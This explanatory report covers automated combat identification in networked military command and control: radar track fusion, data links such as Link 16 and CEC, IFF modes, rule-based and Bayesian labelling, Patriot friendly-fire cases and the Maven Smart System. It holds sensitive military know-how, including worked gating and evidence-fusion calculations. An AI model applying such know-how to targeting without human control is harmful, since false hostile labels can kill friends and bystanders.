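# Automated threat identification in networked military command and control

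## Networked command and control and the identification problem

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and equipment by which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) compares NATO's definition with the American one. NATO's definition centres on the commander's authority and responsibility. The American definition, as given in the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), also lists the means, which are personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures. Software counts as equipment on that list, though personnel used to do much of what it does in a modern headquarters.

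In a networked force, radars, satellites, drones, ships, aircraft and headquarters share what they detect. A destroyer can then fire at an aircraft that only another ship's radar has picked up, and a headquarters can order a strike on a vehicle that nobody there has observed directly. This creates an identification problem, because whoever acts on a detection often has only the network's record of it. A person or program must judge whether the object is friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown, with enough confidence to act, a task the military calls *combat identification*. Software increasingly proposes the identification, along with an estimate of how dangerous the object is.

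### From single radars to networks

A gun battery with its own radar needs no network, but its crew cannot detect aircraft beyond that radar's range. This limit became urgent for the United States in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. According to the history published by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a committee under the physicist George Valley found that the country's warning radars were too far apart. Radar cannot detect what is below its horizon, so a bomber that flew low for about a tenth of its journey could pass between the stations and reach almost any American city. The committee proposed placing many radars close together and sending their signals over telephone lines to a central computer, which would work out the positions of aircraft as they approached. In September 1950 the group tested the idea at an airfield in Massachusetts. An aircraft flew past a radar, which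 sent its signal over a telephone line to a computer, and the result appeared on the computer's monitor.

This trial led to the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. Its first computer went into operation in July 1958, and full deployment followed in 1963. "Semi-automatic" was accurate, since each centre had more than 100 operator stations. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, the main threat had moved from bombers to missiles by the time SAGE was complete.

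Warships had a similar problem at closer range. The Computer History Museum's *Managing the Threat* describes how the fast aircraft and missiles of the 1950s forced crews to process and coordinate a flood of information, and how the US Navy responded with the Naval Tactical Data System, in use from the early 1960s. *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*, on the engineering history site ETHW, recounts that McNally, who drew up the concept, wanted an automatic radio link between all the computers in a task force, so that every ship would share the work of tracking and show the same picture of the battle. Such a radio network is called a *data link*, and it passes tracks and orders between platforms in a fixed message format. Link 16 is the main NATO example today.

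Each service kept building systems for its own part of the battle, and analysts had to carry information between them. *Defense Command and Control*, a 2025 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes "swivel chair" analysis, in which a person reads data from one system and types it into another. The United States aims to end this through Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which would connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and with allies. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022) traces the effort to senior officials' judgement that existing C2 could not meet the demands of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command and Control Strategy* (2022) is organised around three functions: sense, make sense and act. Artificial intelligence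 is meant mainly for "make sense", where machines are to extract and combine data directly from the sensors to shorten the commander's decision cycle.

The Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) describes CJADC2 as "not a single system" in *CJADC2*. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute, likewise treats the term as the name of a capability, not a programme. CJADC2 is also unfinished, and in April 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments and measure its progress. Nobody can therefore test CJADC2 as such, and tests and accidents concern particular radars, links, programs and crews.

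### One object through the chain

Suppose an unexpected aircraft approaches a group of warships. A radar on one ship receives an echo that stands out from the background noise, which is *detection*. Software joins that echo to the ones that follow and opens a *track*, the network's running record of one object's position, motion, number and identity label. According to the FAS description of Link 11, an older naval data link, the ship's computer then compares the new track with those it already holds, which helps to keep it from recording one aircraft as two. After identification, the computer transmits the track to every other unit in the net if the ship is responsible for reporting it.

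*Identification* gives the track its label. On Link 11 an operator, preset rules in the program, or both assigned the label, so automated identification is much older than machine learning. *Threat evaluation* then ranks tracks by how soon and how seriously they could do harm. McNally's specification required a computer to calculate the relative threat of each hostile or unknown target, rank the targets and recommend how to assign weapons to the most threatening. A 1957 contract specification for the Marine Corps, cited in ETHW's *The Marine Tactical Data System and the Airborne Tactical Data System*, called for much the same treatment of unidentified and hostile aircraft. In both designs an unidentified aircraft could rank as a threat alongside aircraft labelled hostile.

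The next step is the *decision* to fire, warn or wait. Commanders make it under rules of engagement, the orders that state when and on what evidence their units may use force. *Engagement* directs a weapon at the object, and *assessment* establishes what happened and whether a second attempt is needed. In SAGE, computers steered interceptors towards the bombers, and the interceptors then sent an assessment of the raid back to the centre. Software can take over detection, tracking, identification, threat evaluation and much of the engagement, and it can help with assessment. It can also make the decision if commanders have set the conditions beforehand.

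Strikes on ground targets follow a comparable sequence under other names: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force. No step is named "identify", but Italy stated in a reservation to the alliance's targeting doctrine, one of several published by NATO (2016), that positive identification of the target belongs in the "fix" step in fast-moving cases.

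Software is now used in the later steps of this sequence too. The main US platform is the Maven Smart System (MSS). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an October 2026 licence opened it to every Marine Corps command. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, an operator selects an object the software has detected, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result on a sensor feed. Analysts are still responsible for checking the software's labels. The main argument for automating the early steps is the volume of data. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery.

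### Three questions and seven labels

People often treat what an object is, whose it is, and whether it is dangerous now as a single question, which causes a good deal of confusion about machine identification.

The first question is what type of object it is, such as a fighter, an airliner or a truck carrying a rocket launcher. Recognition software mostly works on this question. Type identifies the side an object belongs to only when no other side uses that type, and opposing forces sometimes use the same model of aircraft or truck. Danger has to be assessed separately because it depends on position, speed, weapons and intent, and can change within a minute. An enemy transport plane flying home, for example, poses no immediate threat.

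Military map symbols keep type and ownership apart. In the Department of Defense standard the picture inside a symbol shows the kind of object, and the frame around it shows its identity. The vocabulary for identity comes from a NATO agreement, STANAG 1241, with which NATO (2005) set common terms for members to use when they exchange tactical information. (A later edition has replaced that one.)

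| Label | Meaning | Colour on the display |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The track has not yet gone through identification | Yellow |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track without being able to identify it | Yellow |
| Assumed friend | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin suggest a friend | Cyan |
| Friend | It belongs to a friendly nation, faction or group | Cyan |
| Neutral | The signs are that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | Green |
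| Suspect | Its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality make it potentially hostile | Red |
| Hostile | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat to friendly forces | Red |

Strictly speaking, pending is a condition, while the other six are identities. Pending means that identification has not been attempted, whereas unknown means that an attempt failed. This difference matters in practice, but both appear in yellow.

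The label "friend" describes belonging, whereas "hostile" describes threat and can be assigned on behaviour alone. A civilian aircraft that behaves oddly enough can therefore be labelled hostile under the standard. Partly for this reason, the definition includes a caution that the label "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage". The standard also uses "zombie" for a suspect air track that obeys air traffic control or follows a recognised traffic pattern, which is also how an airliner behaves. Displays may show civilian objects in purple, but the symbol turns red once the object is labelled suspect or hostile.

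A label gives a category without a probability, so an officer on another ship who receives a red symbol cannot tell from its colour how strong the evidence was. For units, equipment and installations, however, the standard provides an optional text field with a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the report.

### Two settings

Air defence and ground targeting differ so much in the time and evidence available for identification that a finding from one does not automatically apply to the other.

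In air and missile defence, the object is usually moving fast towards whoever must decide what to do about it. A missile that crosses a ship's radar horizon 25 kilometres away at 300 metres a second arrives in 83 seconds, and every step from detection to engagement must fit within that time. Identification friend or foe (IFF) helps defenders by sending aircraft a coded radio query that friendly ones can answer, but a lack of reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile.

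Buildings, parked vehicles and people on foot generally give no such answer. Analysts who select ground targets rely on imagery, intercepted signals and databases, including lists of places and objects that forces must not strike. The time they have varies widely. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* distinguishes deliberate targeting, where there is time to put the target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, for targets identified too late to be included. Both can apply to mobile or fixed targets.

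The planning cycle for American air operations takes 72 hours. In *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare*, a study for the US Air Force, Lingel, Hagen and colleagues (2020) judged this cycle unsuited to a digital world and expected the balance to shift towards dynamic planning. Benitez (2017), in *It's About Time*, recounts an early example, in which Saddam Hussein was reportedly seen in Baghdad at about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003. A bomber changed course for the site at 2:48 and had struck it by 3 p.m. In other cases analysts may build up a file over months, and the danger is that it goes out of date, because a building's use can change after somebody has entered it in a database.

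### Two errors and three human roles

A *false hostile* is a friendly, neutral or civilian object labeled as an enemy or a military target. A *missed threat* is a dangerous object that the system fails to detect, labels as harmless or ranks too low. With given sensors and software, reducing one kind of error increases the other. For example, if a program scores each track and labels it hostile above some threshold, lowering the threshold makes the program miss fewer attackers but label more airliners and friendly aircraft as hostile. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence or better use of it.

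The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A ship's crew that misses an incoming missile may be dead within two minutes. A targeting cell that passes over a doubtful vehicle 200 kilometres away has often lost only an opportunity, though the vehicle may go on to attack someone else. In either setting, a false hostile identification can kill friends or bystanders if a person or system acts on it, so the human role in that decision matters.

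People can approve each action, so that no weapon fires without their consent. They can let the software proceed unless they interrupt, which Lingel and colleagues describe with the common phrase "on-the-loop." Or they can set rules in advance for the software to apply. In its 2022 strategy, the Department of Defense expects AI tools to create a need for "pre-approved, event-driven" authorities, but does not specify how far software and junior commanders would each act on them.

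If the operator is overloaded or absent, a system that needs approval will not attack, whereas a system that the operator can only veto will go ahead. With preset rules, people make the judgement hours or months earlier, without knowing about the particular aircraft. A single system can also combine these roles. For example, it may label tracks by preset rules, rank them while an operator watches, and fire only on approval. The assurance that "a human decides" therefore means little unless it specifies the step at which the human decides and whether that person can check the label.

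### Public evidence and secrecy

Several kinds of evidence show how well these arrangements work. Design documents and calculations show how errors can arise and spread, but not how often they do so in service. Tests of recognition software measure error rates for the images and conditions that the testers chose. Experiments with operators show how people respond to a machine's suggestion when no lives depend on it. Exercises and audits cover whole networks, but with scripted opponents and few published numbers. An accident inquiry can reconstruct a single failure almost second by second, but it cannot show how often the same equipment and crew got it right. Wartime records are closest to real use, but they often come from parties with a stake in how events are portrayed. Legal and policy texts set out what people are supposed to do. Secrecy limits nearly all of this evidence. The DoD Office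 of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025), a review of part of the CJADC2 strategy, is public only in redacted form, and the technical volume behind the study by Lingel and colleagues is not public. Within the forces, GAO found that overly restrictive classification rules significantly hinder the sharing of C2 data. Governments seldom publish the figure that outsiders would most like to have, the rate at which fielded systems mislabel objects in ordinary service.

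## System design: how a network builds a shared picture

Manuals, engineering papers and manufacturers' descriptions are the most openly available sources on military networks. They show what designers intended a system to do and which faults they expected, but not how well it performs in use.

Nearly all the designs have to combine reports from several sensors into one track for each object. Identification depends on this step because the network attaches its labels to tracks. If it splits one aircraft into two tracks, the friendly label may stay with only one of them, and if it merges two aircraft into one track, one can be given the other's label.

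### From reports to a track

Suppose radars on two ships detect the same airliner. Each radar reports a range, a bearing and perhaps a height, but nothing that links its report to the other. Software has to work out from these measurements that both reports describe the same aircraft.

To build a shared picture, the network first needs an accurate time stamp on each measurement. The two radars sweep past the airliner at different moments, and an airliner covers about 250 metres a second, so a four-second clock error misplaces it by a kilometre. In the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a system for sharing radar data, every unit carries a caesium clock. According to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an account by the laboratory that conceived the system, the clocks agree to within microseconds, a precision that both the tracking and the radio need.

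Next, the software puts both reports on a common map. A ship's radar measures from the ship's own position, so the software needs the ship's location and heading at the time of the measurement. If the ship's north reference is 0.6 degrees out, an aircraft 100 km away appears about a kilometre from its true position. The review *Radar networks* (2020) groups such faults with unsynchronised clocks as *registration errors*. A common remedy is to estimate the error from the difference between two sensors' reports of the same object.

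The airliner has also moved since the last update, so the software must predict where it should be now. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of each object's position and velocity and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. The filter moves the estimate forward along the expected path and widens the uncertainty, because the aircraft may have turned. When a new measurement arrives, the filter takes a weighted average of the prediction and the measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. This reduces the uncertainty, and the cycle repeats. A filter that assumes steady flight will lag behind an aircraft in a hard turn until several measurements have corrected the estimate.

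To match reports to tracks, the software sets a *gate* around each predicted position and ignores any report that falls outside it. The gate's size depends on the errors of the prediction and the sensor. In dense traffic, gating can cut the candidates for a track from dozens to a handful while keeping nearly all the true matches, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Several reports may still fit the same track. In *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026), a civilian road-traffic study, the software applied a simple rule. It sorted the remaining report-track pairs by distance and accepted the closest first, using each report and each track only once. More elaborate trackers keep several possible pairings open until later reports show which is right, but this takes a lot of computing.

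A report that matches nothing may be a new object or just noise, so the software opens a tentative track and confirms it only after further reports. It also needs a rule for when to drop a track. The road-traffic tracker dropped a vehicle after more than 50 missed updates, or about five seconds. A naval radar needs a different limit, but the trade-off is the same. Dropping tracks early loses aircraft that pass behind a hill, while dropping them late fills the display with objects that are no longer there. An aircraft that reappears after its track has been dropped may get a new track number, and someone has to identify it again.

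Once the track is firm, the unit gives it a number and shares it. All units must use the same number for the same object, since orders and warnings refer to the object by that number. Each new measurement then updates the position, but the label stays the same until an operator or a rule changes it.

### A worked example of misalignment

Suppose the first ship's radar has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 300 metres along each axis of the map, and the second ship's has 400 metres. If the errors are independent, the combined typical error is √(300² + 400²) = 500 metres along each axis. After the software adjusts both reports to the same time and map, they are 900 metres apart.

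The software divides this distance by the combined error, which gives 1.8, and squares the result to get 3.24. This is below 9.21, the threshold that admits 99% of genuine pairs in two dimensions, so the software merges the reports. With these radars, it would accept any pair up to about 1.5 km apart.

Merging also reduces the position error to 240 metres per axis, which is smaller than that of either radar alone. The better radar gets 64% of the weight and the other 36%, which puts the merged position 324 metres from the first ship's report.

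If the second ship's map is off by 1 km in the direction that already separates the reports, the reports lie 1,900 metres apart, or 3.8 times the combined error. The squared figure, 14.44, fails the test, so the network shows two objects where there is one. If the aircraft answered the first ship's IFF query, that ship's track would carry a friendly label, but the duplicate may lack it and appear as an unknown aircraft flying beside a friendly one.

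Such splits would be fairly common. With correct alignment and normally distributed errors, one genuine pair in 100 fails the test. With a 1 km alignment error, about one in five fails, and the software repeats the test as new reports come in. A wider gate would prevent many of these splits but would also merge more separate aircraft. Even with the original gate, the software can treat a fighter and an airliner 900 metres apart as one object, unless height, speed or IFF replies distinguish them.

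In 1981, Miller and David warned in *Battle Group Gridlock Demonstration* that a split track could lead a group of ships to fire too many weapons at one target, and that a merged track could lead them to fire too few. The Navy's remedy was *gridlock*, which used one ship as the reference for the rest. Every other ship compared its own positions for certain aircraft with the reference ship's, worked out corrections, and applied them to all the tracks it sent or received. At the time, crews did this by hand every 30 to 45 minutes, or when they noticed a large error on the display. They could read the corrections in use but could not tell whether those corrections were right.

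To measure the problem, the engineers recorded the same air traffic for half an hour from two radar sites near Washington, 35 nautical miles apart. Although they knew the exact position of both sites, the tracks did not line up, because the bearing errors varied with the direction the radar was pointing. The fleet's program did not correct for this. A new program that estimated seven corrections reduced the mismatch almost to the level of the radars' random noise. The test used recorded data from fixed sites on land, so it showed that the method worked but not how well it would perform at sea.

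Gridlock also left a second error uncorrected, because it aligned the ships with one another but not necessarily with the Earth. A whole group could therefore have the same error in position. Satellite navigation has made this much less likely where ships can receive it. Without that signal, an airliner in the middle of its air corridor may appear outside the corridor on every display.

### Data links that pass finished tracks

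Link 16 connects units that each do their own tracking. A ship or radar aircraft forms a track and transmits it, and the receiving computers try to match it with the tracks they already hold. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a manual for US forces, describes how the network divides time into 12-second frames of 1,536 slots, each just under eight milliseconds long. Units transmit in the slots that planners have assigned them, so no central station has to call on them in turn, as one did on Link 11. Distant units depend on relays because the radio works only along a line of sight.

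A track message has separate fields for environment, identity, platform, activity, specific type and nationality. In the manual's example, these fields contain air, friendly, fighter, combat air patrol, F/A-18 and Canadian. Like military map symbols, the format records type and identity separately.

Each track also has a quality number from 0 to 15. A 15 requires a position accurate to better than 50 feet (15 metres), while a 0 marks a track from a unit without its own integrated sensors. Link 11's scale stopped at 7, and each type of platform defined its own values, so the same number from two ships could mean different things. Even the better scale measures only the accuracy of an object's position, so a mislabelled airliner can have a quality of 15.

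Friendly units regularly broadcast their own position and identity in encrypted form. The manual describes this as one of the link's most important benefits because it can reduce friendly fire. Only units that have a terminal and are in contact with the network can broadcast this way, so a missing broadcast, like a missing IFF reply, does not show that an aircraft is hostile.

Two units on the same link did not always have the same picture. On ships with older combat software, a processor translated Link 16 messages into the older format, which lost some content and accuracy, and operators could not tell which link a message had come from. The Navy's F-14D fighter did not process tracks from the main surveillance channel and instead received selected tracks from a control aircraft. The manual is from 2000 and much of this equipment is no longer in use, but the problem recurs whenever forces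 connect old and new systems.

### Networks that pass measurements

CEC units share data at an earlier stage, exchanging radar measurements before any unit has turned them into a track. Every unit then runs the same calculation on the same data, weighting each measurement by the accuracy of the radar that made it, so all units produce the same tracks with the same track numbers. When one ship's radar loses an aircraft behind a cliff, other ships' measurements keep the track going. With an ordinary data link, the ship's computer would have to extend the track by prediction alone and might lose it or confuse it with another.

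Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares radar data accurately enough for a ship to fire at a target its own radars never detect and guide the missile with another ship's data. By 2018, CEC was on more than 140 ships, aircraft and Marine Corps land units, according to a progress note added that year when Bath's *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* (2002) was republished.

CEC can also standardise identification. An operator on the controlling unit enters rules based on IFF replies, speed, and position relative to borders and airways, and all units apply them. This prevents two ships from giving one aircraft different labels, but it also removes a chance to catch errors. Crews who judge separately may disagree, which gives them a reason to look again, whereas units that apply the same rule to the same data will agree even if the rule is bad. Each unit also receives every other unit's false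 tracks. The designers found that a rate of false tracks one ship could tolerate was often too high for a network, so they added further filtering.

The US Army's counterpart, the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), is meant to end the practice of building each air-defence system as a closed set of radar, launchers and control station. *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), lists the main parts. Interface kits connect Patriot launchers, Patriot radars and the smaller Sentinel radars to a common network. Relays extend the network, and soldiers in engagement operations centres direct the sensors and the engagement of air threats.

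A radar's data travels through its interface kit, and if necessary through a relay, to the operations centres. Software there combines it with data from other radars into a single air picture and helps to choose a weapon. *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* (Williams, 2026) describes the principle as "any sensor, best weapon". A launcher can therefore use a distant radar when a hill blocks the nearest one, and the network reroutes data around a part that fails. When a radar detects an enemy missile launch, the network can pass the launch point to units that might strike it, either for a quick human decision or for automated engagement. Williams is the technical director of the Army office that manages IBCS, so this account of the system's purpose comes from someone with an interest in it.

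The design is spreading. *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance* (ASDNews, 2025), a manufacturer's release, describes IBCS as in production, fielded in Poland and planned for US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Each platoon of the Army's new short-range launchers will have its own IBCS operations centre and Sentinel radar, according to DOT&E. GPS Daily's *MDA Tech bridges gap between disparate sensors fire control systems* describes a New Mexico test in which engineers connected the IBCS network to CEC, then added data from two F-35 fighters and a Marine Corps radar. Because the networks had been developed separately, the test posed a harder version of the alignment and matching problems described above.

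Anyone can therefore learn how IBCS connects a radar to a launcher. But DOT&E put its findings on performance, and the faults it wanted the Army to correct, in a classified March 2023 report, so the public can't learn how often the system's combined tracks are correct.

### Maven Smart System: a platform for data

Air-defence networks pass radar data between machines in seconds. The Maven Smart System (MSS) puts much more varied material on one map for people to use, including satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. The installation at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in industry told CSIS that the number had since grown considerably.

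Matching is harder with such material. A satellite image of a truck at 10:00 and a radio signal from the same street at 10:20 may come from one vehicle or two, with no continuous track to link them. The CSIS account, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents, covers the display and workflow but not the rules for deciding such cases. Old entries are also a problem. A radar track lapses when updates stop, but a detection from a single image can stay on a map after the vehicle has left, unless a person or a rule removes it.

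Recognition software first marks objects in the imagery. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. On a standard military display, yellow means pending or unknown rather than a potential target. Users check the labels, order the strike and assess the result in the same interface, where another program proposes and ranks weapons for the chosen target.

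Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Transferring data between programs less often reduces copying errors and delay, but it also gives a second person fewer chances to take a fresh look at the target, unless commanders build that check into the workflow.

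The Maven Smart System (MSS) grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over. "Maven" is still the name of the wider programme, which includes recognition software, while MSS is the platform that displays and uses the results. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency handled imagery and the recognition models, and the Pentagon's digital and AI office paid for licences and ran the text functions.

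MSS grew quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a five-year agreement in May 2024 was to bring MSS to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces by region or function. A year later, the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps reaches deal with Palantir for Maven Smart System*. By March 2026, every combatant command was using MSS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

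That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make MSS a programme of record, a formally approved acquisition with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) mentioned the order eight days before the deadline but did not report that officials had carried it out. Feinberg also moved oversight of MSS to the digital and AI office, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management platform. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) attributes the whole sum to Maven, but the budget documents that CSIS quotes name both.

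Anthropic supplied the platform's language models, which let users ask questions about the data in ordinary sentences, until a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the models' use. Il Foglio reported in September that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic.

MSS had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, and a senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper linked that rise to the war with Iran. Terrill reports that about 5,500 people in the Marine Corps used it in one month that summer, although the licence then covered only certain commands and one secret network.

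Many of these people are not involved in choosing targets. The Marines use an MSS application to file routine situation reports, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among the newer uses. The user count shows how widely the Pentagon has distributed the software but does not measure the accuracy of the labels.

### NATO, Ukraine and China

NATO acquired its own version of MSS in March 2025. Each member of the alliance decides which of its intelligence the others may see, a difficulty that a single country largely avoids. MSS includes a tool that tracks the rules on disclosure to foreign partners, handles requests and distributes what staff may release. Two allied headquarters can therefore have different objects on their maps even when they run the same software.

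Ukraine's Delta developed closer to the front, from work by Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group of drone operators and programmers. The Ministry of Defence later took it over. Units use ordinary laptops, tablets and phones to see enemy positions on a shared map, which combines drone video, satellite images and reports from people on the ground. Like MSS, Delta is a platform for combining varied data, not a network for guiding missiles. Having many contributors gives it wide coverage but makes duplicate reports likely, as when two drone crews report the same tank from different angles.

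China publishes much less about its systems. Since 2022, the Pentagon has reported on a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, which would use networked sensors, large data sets and AI to find weak points in an opponent's forces. The concept indicates what China aims to do, but not what its units have in service.

Chinese military writers are more forthcoming about the American system. *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an October 2026 article by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin in 中国军网, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, covers MSS and the US military's adoption of AI. It describes the platform as aligning data in time and space, removing duplicates and correcting conflicts, which are the same steps that build a radar track. Zhang and Li also write that recognition becomes markedly less accurate under heavy jamming, in cities and against camouflage, and that the volume of output can overload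 commanders. They give no figures or test reports, so the article is better evidence of where Chinese officers would look for weak points than of how often MSS fails.

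## System design: how software labels a contact and ranks it as a threat

Once a network has a track, a person or a program must assign it an identity. Designers can use a coded question that friendly aircraft can answer, fixed rules about behaviour, statistical combination of evidence, and neural networks trained on examples. Language models, the newest method, work on the output of the others. Most systems use more than one method, and the colour of a track's symbol seldom shows which one produced the label.

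### Identification friend or foe

An IFF exchange needs an *interrogator* and a *transponder*. The interrogator, on a ship, aircraft or missile battery, transmits a coded series of pulses. The transponder, on the aircraft being identified, decodes them and sends a coded reply. RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe* gives the usual frequencies as 1030 MHz for the interrogation and 1090 MHz for the reply. The interrogator checks the reply against the codes it holds. The reply's direction and delay also show where the aircraft is, so the software can attach the reply to a track. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AWACS tests new identification system*, only a platform with an interrogator can send the interrogation, so an aircraft with just a transponder can reply to others but cannot check them.

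The equipment works in several *modes*. Airliners use Mode 3 to report to air traffic control, and Mode C adds their altitude. Anyone with an ordinary transponder can reply in these modes, so a reply does not prove that an aircraft is friendly. Mode 4 encrypts the exchange, and its replacement, Mode 5, uses stronger encryption. The Pentagon office in charge of the equipment ordered all US systems to convert to Mode 5 by June 2020, according to Asia Times.

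DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* describes two other improvements in Mode 5. Transponders wait a random time before replying, so that replies from closely spaced aircraft don't overlap. A unit about to fire can send a "lethal interrogation", a final query that a Mode 5 transponder answers even in standby.

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply can have many causes. An airliner has no military codes, so it cannot answer in Mode 4 or 5. A friendly fighter may have a broken transponder or an out-of-date code, or a hill may block the signal. The interrogator may also be faulty. The crew of the silent aircraft may not know that there is a problem. According to McCarthy's 2013 MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, some power failures in the British Tornado's IFF equipment might not have produced a cockpit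 warning. The procedures for flying without IFF helped only crews who knew that theirs had failed.

A sound identification method can still fail because of how it is installed, and a correct identification may not reach everyone who needs it. In a joint test off the US East Coast in June 2013, some command systems identified aircraft by Mode 5 but could not pass the result directly over Link 16. DOT&E traced this to the services' uneven adoption of the latest message standard. Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, could not join the test at the start because the published instructions for turning on its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. The Navy later corrected the manual and the services planned new software, so these findings apply to the equipment as it was in 2013.

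### Rules on behaviour and emissions

A rule compares a track with conditions written in advance. One rule might label an aircraft neutral if it stays inside an airway, flies at an airliner's height and speed, and answers in Mode 3. Another might label an aircraft suspect if it crosses a certain line without a flight plan. The rules use speed, height, route, IFF replies and radio or radar emissions to produce a label, usually without a probability.

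On Aegis ships, the crew enters such if-then statements as *doctrine*. Some statements assign identities to tracks, while others govern which weapons the system prepares or fires when a track meets the conditions. The crew can switch between sets of statements as the situation changes. Rules run quickly, and an officer can read one to see why it produced a label, which is much harder with a neural network.

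Rules fail when aircraft do not behave as the rules assume. An airliner that flies round a thunderstorm leaves its airway, and an attacker who knows the airway can fly along it. Rules also give different labels to nearly identical measurements that fall on either side of a limit. If the limit is 300 metres a second, an aircraft measured at 299 gets a different label from one measured at 301, although the radar's error may be larger than the difference.

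Identifying a contact by its emissions takes a different kind of rule. A receiver picks up an aircraft's or ship's radar, measures features such as frequency and pulse pattern, and looks for a match in a library of known emitters, which lists the platforms that carry each one. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* simulates a case with a library of 135 platforms, two of which differ by a single emitter. A receiver cannot tell those two apart by their emissions until that emitter transmits. The simulation also assumes a 30% chance of a false report. If a crew switches its radar off, the receiver has nothing to match. Even a perfect match identifies only the type of equipment, which both sides may own.

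The US Army's Patriot air-defence system uses rules to sort tracks into categories, including one for anti-radiation missiles, which attack radars by homing in on their signals. The criteria include the flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. McCarthy explains that the range of profiles could be very broad because it had to cover many missile types from around the world. Broader criteria identify more missiles but also fit more friendly aircraft. After a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado in 2003, the British inquiry concluded that the criteria should have more closely matched the missiles known to be in the area.

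Under this rule, a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder loses the evidence that it is friendly and also meets one of the conditions for the missile category. If an operator interrogates the contact again and gets no answer, the silence appears to confirm the missile label, although the same fault caused both missing replies.

The mode the crew has chosen determines how the system acts on a track's category. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, describes two modes, and software sorts the tracks in both. In semi-automatic mode the crew must respond before the system engages, while in automatic mode it engages without them. According to the presentation, the panel shows friendly tracks in green, unknown tracks in amber and hostile tracks in red. Standard military symbols use green for neutral, so an operator who moves between displays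 has to relearn what green means.

### Combining evidence: a worked example

A rule treats each condition as met or not met, whereas Bayesian methods measure how strongly each observation favours one explanation over another. They start with a *prior*, the probability that a contact is hostile before any observations are considered, and adjust it by comparing how often hostile and friendly contacts would produce the observed sensor readings.

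Suppose 1% of contacts are hostile and the rest are friendly. Hostile contacts never answer IFF, and friendly ones fail to answer 5% of the time. A steep, fast, missile-like flight profile is seen in 90% of hostile contacts and 2% of friendly ones. These rates give the following counts for 100,000 contacts.

| | Hostile | Friendly |
|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| No IFF reply | 1,000 | 4,950 |
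| No reply and missile-like profile | 900 | 99 |
| The same observations with a broken interrogator | 900 | 1,980 |

With a working interrogator, 999 contacts show both signs and 900 of them are hostile. The probability that such a contact is hostile is therefore about 90%. In a single line:

P(hostile) = (0.01 × 1 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.02) ≈ 0.90

Silence alone would have raised the probability from 1% to only 17%, and the profile alone to 31%.

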